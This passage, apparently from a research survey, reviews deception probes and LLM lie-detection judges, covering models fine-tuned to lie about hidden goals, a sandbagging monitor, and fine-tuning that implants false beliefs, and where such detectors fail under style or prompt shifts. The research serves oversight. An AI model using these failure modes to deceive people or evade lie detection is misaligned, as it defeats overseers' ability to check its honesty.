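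The choice of threshold had also inflated the original probe's reported performance. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, had reported that it caught 96% of deceptive role-play answers at a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using individual tokens instead of whole answers. With this corrected, the probe caught 73%. A probe can also have a high AUROC and still catch few cases at a low false alarm rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but caught only 18.9% of the cases when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns.

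Fine-tuning was not the only reason for the drop. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were at chance even when Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the Gender Secret instructions in a prompt instead of fine-tuning it. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop. All 13 models came from two closely related base models, and lies that emerge from ordinary training may look different inside a model.

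### What deception probes respond to

An instruction to lie changes much more than whether the answer is true, so a probe can learn to recognise the instruction, the role the model is playing, or the fact that an answer breaks a rule, instead of falsehood.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), models answered factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther. The models wrote the false answers themselves, unlike in the earlier persona experiments. Any answer that contradicted the normal assistant's counted as a lie. With Llama 3.3 70B, the Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.86 and the Did-You-Lie probe 0.90. But every false answer followed a character's system prompt and every true one followed the assistant's, so a probe could tell them apart by the prompt alone. When both answers followed the character's prompt,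 the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.33.

In another of their tests, the instruction was to give the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer followed the instruction. All but one of the earlier probes ranked the answers backwards, with scores below 0.4. The exception had failed on the original persona test.

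von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, including questions for which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. It scored 0.98 on the persona test with the shared prompt and 1.00 on the bracket test. The second result is unsurprising, because they had designed the training data to remove that shortcut. The persona result is more impressive. They still expect other shortcuts to exist, partly because the Did-You-Lie probe passed all their shortcut tests almost perfectly on Gemma 4 31B but scored only 0.17 on the persona test.

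*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 when the test answers resembled the training data. Scores were much lower when the model wrote in one of eight other styles, such as a pirate's or Shakespeare's, averaging 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.49 for the largest. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised scores on the other four to about 0.98 for both models, so the narrow training data had caused most of the failure.

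The same study tested whether the probes only track entropy, which could happen if lying made a model less certain of its next word. It measured entropy with the logit lens and compared it with the probes' scores. The strongest correlation had a magnitude of 0.454, and removing the part of the scores that entropy could predict changed AUROC by at most 0.004, so these probes track more than entropy.

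The probes may not detect lies either. The main dataset labelled answers as deceptive because the system prompt had asked for falsehoods, but the models sometimes answered correctly anyway. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled "deceptive" may not have been deceptive. The probes could not distinguish failed attempts at deception from successful ones, which suggests that they mostly responded to the instruction.

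More varied data has produced the strongest result so far. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, using activations from six layers and many tokens. In most of the training examples, the model contradicted a fact that appeared earlier in the conversation. They then ran two models with different hidden goals on the same text, a denial of one of those goals. The denial was a lie only for the model that had the goal. Their largest probe separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials.

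No detector that reads only the text of the denial could do this. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes are highly effective in the Institute's setting, where Cooney and colleagues had found their own probes ineffective. This is good evidence that the earlier failures came at least partly from the probes and their training data rather than from a lack of information in the activations. The probe may still have recognised a goal familiar from the model's training rather than the lie. Testing the probe on a model that has the same goal but openly admits it would help to separate the two explanations.

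Some researchers would rather use several narrow probes than look for a universal one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for matching probes to kinds of deception. Its best scores are optimistic, however, because each comes from whichever probe did best on that test set.

### Judges that read the text

In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest, a competition to detect lies by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. The organisers judged whether a statement was a lie by comparing it with the model's own consistent beliefs, as in the MASK benchmark. The research group EleutherAI, which led for most of the month and finished second on the public leaderboards, described its results in a blog post.

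EleutherAI's main detector was Qwen 3.5 9B, a model much smaller than those it judged. The judge first answered the question itself without seeing the reply. It then rewrote the reply as a list of claims and decided whether the reply was honest or deceptive, doing so twice with the order of the two options swapped. This method had an average AUROC of 0.926, while the organisers' three probes averaged between 0.57 and 0.64. Adding signals from inside the tested model raised the score only to 0.945. Most of the lies in the development data were simple false facts, such as a wrong atomic number for hydrogen, which a judge can check from memory.

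After the competition, EleutherAI ran five linear probes on a wider collection of datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but ranked the answers backwards on at least one new dataset, by a statistically significant margin.

The judge could also fail when the tested model knows something that the judge doesn't. EleutherAI selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always got right and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, in which the model said it didn't know. That reply was a lie only for the first 60. Three judges separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question predicted the group even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges apparently used their own knowledge to estimate what Gemma knew.

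Fine-tuning a model to report its own lies has also transferred poorly to new types of lie. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models on half of the types of lie in their study. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 on its own lies without this training. Models generally did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had.

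### Honest mistakes

High scores on these tests are little evidence that a detector can catch honest mistakes, because the researchers mostly left such mistakes out. Cooney and colleagues discarded trivia questions that the model got wrong in a neutral setting, and von Klinski and colleagues did the same with their factual questions. A perfect lie detector should score about 0.5 at separating honest mistakes from honest correct answers, since neither is a lie.

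*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) gives an example involving behaviour rather than facts. It compares two versions of Gemma 3 4B trained to be hostile in certain cases. In the middle layers, a probe for deceptive intent had a detection rate of 100% for one version and 0% for the other. This is weak evidence, because the rate for the unmodified model was 38% in those layers and 100% in the last layers.

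Judges that read the text tend to make the opposite error and treat mistakes as lies. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* that a monitor looking for deliberate underperformance tended to give wrong answers higher suspicion scores (a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion). EleutherAI's prompt told the judge to call a reply deceptive if it confidently stated even one false claim. That rule helps find falsehoods of any kind, but it doesn't show that the model lied. The judge will also miss any misconception it shares with the tested model.

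Some false statements are hard to classify as either lies or honest mistakes. Hopkins and colleagues gave models examples in which a star always marked the correct option, then put the star on a wrong one. Some models chose the starred option and explained their choice without mentioning the star. The researchers labelled these explanations as lies, but suggest that the models may have had no access to the real reason for their choice. If so, the explanations were honest mistakes, and the labels trained the detector to detect knowledge that the models did not have.

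Probes' failures on trained lies don't show that they will fail on honest mistakes. A probe for mistakes can use signs such as weak recall or low confidence, which may be absent when a model has learned the right answer but has been trained to deny it.

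## Whether an internal state could track truth at all

Better training data might fix many of the failures described so far. But some arguments, if sound, imply limits that no probe could overcome.

### Facts the model never learned

The simplest limit concerns information:

1. A probe's output depends only on the model's activations.
2. The activations depend only on the model's weights and the text it is processing.
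3. The weights depend only on the training data and on random choices unrelated to the facts, such as the starting weights.
4. So if neither the training data nor the prompt contains information about a fact, no probe can tell true claims about it from false ones better than chance.

The argument is sound, but a model can have information about a fact without having seen the fact stated. A model that has learned to add can judge a sum that never appeared in its training text. Having the information isn't always enough to judge a fact, either. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which may determine the original text even though no practical computation can recover it.

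Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one from other examples. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. If the date was missing from the training text, no probe could pick it out from the 365 possibilities.

A detector could still recognise that the model was guessing. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about birthdays. It has learned 500 dates and gets them right, and it guesses the other 500 and gets one right. A detector that gives every guess a high score and every learned date a low one has an AUROC of 0.999, even though it can't tell the correct guess from the 499 wrong ones. If each question had only two possible answers, about 250 guesses would be right and the same detector's AUROC would be 0.83.

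Some models have an internal signal of ignorance. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few features out of thousands. They called a person, film, song or city known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, including the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

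Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent an answer about a player who didn't exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models. Like a probe applied only to the question, these features can indicate that the model is guessing but not whether the guess is right.

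### Features that fit the same labels

Besides their experiments on negation, Levinstein and Herrmann made a more general argument against probes trained on labels:

1. Training rewards a probe for predicting the labels.
2. People can reliably label only statements whose truth is settled.
3. Among such statements, the true ones also tend to be widely asserted, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists.
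4. A probe that detects any of these features will score about as well as one that detects truth, so its score can't show which of them it detects.

The table shows how far better data can help:

| Statement | True? | Widely asserted? | Accepted by experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan. | no | no | no |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. | no | yes | no |
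| Humans have 48 chromosomes. (in 1950) | no | yes | yes |

The first two statements fit all three features. Adding misconceptions like the third exposes a probe that detects only what people widely assert. The fourth would expose a probe for expert opinion, but an honest expert in 1950 would have labelled it true. Scientists didn't establish the correct number, 46, until 1956. If today's labels contain similar mistakes, a probe for expert opinion will score higher on them than a probe for truth.

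*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that two features can fit the same labels and still diverge badly. In one experiment, the prompt gave a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model was supposed to report the value correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true value and the required answer were always the same, so labels from those trials could not separate them.

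Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. In conversations with rivals, a probe trained only on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value and 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the true value, so the information was still in the activations. However, it had about twice as many training examples and may only have detected a copy of the value from the prompt. In a related test on Llama 3.1 8B, two probes that were perfect with allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

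Jayabahu could fix the problem because the correct labels were known for the rivals too. A theorem in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) depends on a similar condition. It concerns a detector that receives example statements one at a time and must eventually decide whether a model ever produces falsehoods. This is always possible if the detector receives both true and false examples, labelled as such, but it is impossible for most collections of possible worlds if the detector receives only true ones.

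The second result seems to contradict Levinstein and Herrmann, but it assumes that the detector eventually receives a correct label for every possible statement. If the model produces any falsehood, the detector will therefore eventually receive a label marking it false. Nobody can supply such labels for open questions in economics or physics.

How much this matters depends on the detector's purpose. A probe that detected conflict with expert opinion would catch the travel company's error about Sydney, but it wouldn't help much in finding out what a model has worked out about a question experts can't answer.

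### Whether models have beliefs

Some critics argue that language models have no beliefs for a probe to find. In 2021, Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that combine words without reference to meaning. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only predicts which words follow others, so its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit but still needs beliefs about which companies will do well. Similarly, a model could track truth because doing so helps it predict text.

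This reply shows only that models could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann accept this and call the question of whether they do largely empirical, noting that some environments don't reward accurate beliefs. Predicting text also rewards representing other people's opinions, so a probe might find those instead.

### A sentence that denies its own score

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, a blog post from July, argues that no probe could capture truth completely. The argument adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which states that no sufficiently expressive language can fully define truth for its own sentences:

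1. Suppose a probe labels every English sentence TRUE or FALSE.
2. English can describe the probe, so one of these sentences is "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."
3. If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence is true. If it outputs TRUE, the sentence is false.
4. So the probe is wrong about this sentence whatever it outputs.

The argument applies to any probe, linear or not. Jansma also tested it on a simple probe for Qwen3.5-4B that had been trained on 120 sentences. The probe was 94% accurate on 36 other sentences, and its only mistakes were on arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". Its scores for self-denying sentences varied widely with no clear pattern, but it correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone was not the problem.

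Jansma calls this a toy example. The scattered scores add little to the argument, because logic already guarantees that the label is wrong. The model also had no information about the probe, so it could not work out what the probe would output.

Scores between 0 and 1 solve only part of the problem. If "This sentence is not true" has a truth value of *x*, its value should also equal 1 − *x*, so *x* = 0.5 is consistent. But no score works for "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5", because the sentence is true and should score 1 if its score is below 0.5, and is false and should score 0 otherwise. A probe could avoid the error by declining to judge such sentences, but then it would not cover every sentence.

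None of this affects ordinary factual claims. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" doesn't mention a probe, so its truth doesn't depend on the probe's output. The argument proves that every probe gets some sentences wrong, but it doesn't limit how accurate a probe can be on the rest. Even the self-denying sentence has a definite truth value once the probe has run, and a second probe could label it correctly.

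The same trick defeats a human fact-checker, who can't correctly label "The fact-checker will mark this sentence false" but can still check the names of capital cities. Jansma accepts that probes are useful and notes that Tarski's result has not seriously hindered mathematics. The argument rules out an oracle that is right about every sentence, but it gives no reason to think that geography or chemistry lacks a truth direction.

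### How a truth signal could form

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer a reason to expect such a direction. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near false ones. For example, a text that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better.

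Their evidence that falsehoods cluster comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events, about 2.1% of them as "certain-false". Two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as they would by chance. This is weak support, because the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reported that a minister did not resign, the resignation would be labelled "certain-false".

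The rest of the case is stronger. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of two facts, such as a country and its capital followed by a person and their nationality. Both facts were usually correct, but in some sequences random answers replaced both. The model learned to compare the answer it remembered with the one in the text. A simplified, invented version uses three numbers. The remembered capital adds 1 to its own number, the stated capital subtracts 1 from its own, and the third number is always 1. The model then divides all three by their overall length, the square root of the sum of their squares:

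| Statement | Paris | Rome | Constant | Length | Constant after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The capital of France is Rome. | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.58 |

When the remembered and stated capitals match, they cancel. When they differ, both remain, and division shrinks the constant. This happens for any country, so a linear probe can tell whether a statement is true from the constant alone. In the real toy model, this rescaling also makes the model predict the second fact more confidently after a true statement than after a false one.

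When 99% of the training sequences were correct, the model learned the facts within about 1,000 batches, but the truth signal appeared only after about 7,500. The signal also appeared when 99.9% of sequences were correct but not at 100%, so the model apparently needed some false examples to develop it. Small transformers trained on pairs of real sentences went through similar stages.

Ravfogel and colleagues found some of the behaviour this mechanism predicts in Llama 3 8B, though they don't claim that large models use exactly this mechanism. When two false sentences came before a factual prompt instead of true ones, the probability of the right answer was about 4.6 times lower. Moving the activations along the truth direction tended to raise that probability again. The model may also have been copying a pattern of wrong answers, as models did in the experiments with false examples.

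### False claims that training text repeats

This mechanism compares a statement with what the model learned in training, and Ravfogel and colleagues treat the most frequent answer in the training data as the true one. If most of the training text called Sydney the capital of Australia, the signal would mark "Sydney" as true and "Canberra" as false. A probe could read this signal perfectly and still misclassify every misconception the model had learned.

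In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B for each of 24 false claims, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Each time, they used 40,000 synthetic documents that supported the claim and as many ordinary web pages. Standard truth probes then mostly classified the false claims as true and the correct versions as false. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

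Those exceptions are compatible with the frequency explanation, because the original training text must have contained the correct law of gravity many times. They could also mean that it matters how well a claim fits with the model's other knowledge. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since well-known facts both appear often and are closely connected to other facts.

Some trace of the original facts remained. Slocum and colleagues added 20 false and 20 true claims to Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained stricter probes to separate true from false statements on all subjects but one, and tested them on the remaining subject. These probes identified most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. This does not prove that the model disbelieved the claims the probes caught, because the probes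 partly detected how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

### Evidence that would separate truth from a stand-in

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across related statements, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. Each requirement can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and none is enough alone. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's probes were accurate but failed on negation, while contrast-consistent search found coherent features unrelated to truth.

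Coherence, which can be tested without knowing the right answer, is more useful on questions that nobody has settled. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a probe for truth should give "the number is even" and "the number is odd" probabilities that add up to 1. A probe for "accepted by experts" should give both statements a low score, because experts accept neither.

Another test, which Levinstein and Herrmann suggested in their earlier paper, uses statements with known probabilities. The prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, from which someone draws one at random. The probe should give "The ball drawn is purple" a probability of 0.4. The probe's builder can invent any number of such urns, so the probe can't succeed by recognising popular claims. New sums have the same advantage, because a model can calculate that 48,317 plus 26,594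 is 74,911 even though probably nobody has ever written it.

To show that the model uses a representation, researchers have to change it and observe the effect on more of the model's output than a true-or-false label. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a customer who wants to save money asks whether to buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. If moving the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards false makes the model recommend the $75 one, saying it is cheaper, the model is probably using that representation to reason about prices.

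The most direct test of the frequency explanation would be to train a model on thousands of documents that repeat a false claim and a few reliable records that imply the claim is false. Researchers would first need to confirm that the model can draw the right conclusion from the records alone. If a probe still rated the claim as true after the model had inferred that it was false, the probe would be measuring familiarity.
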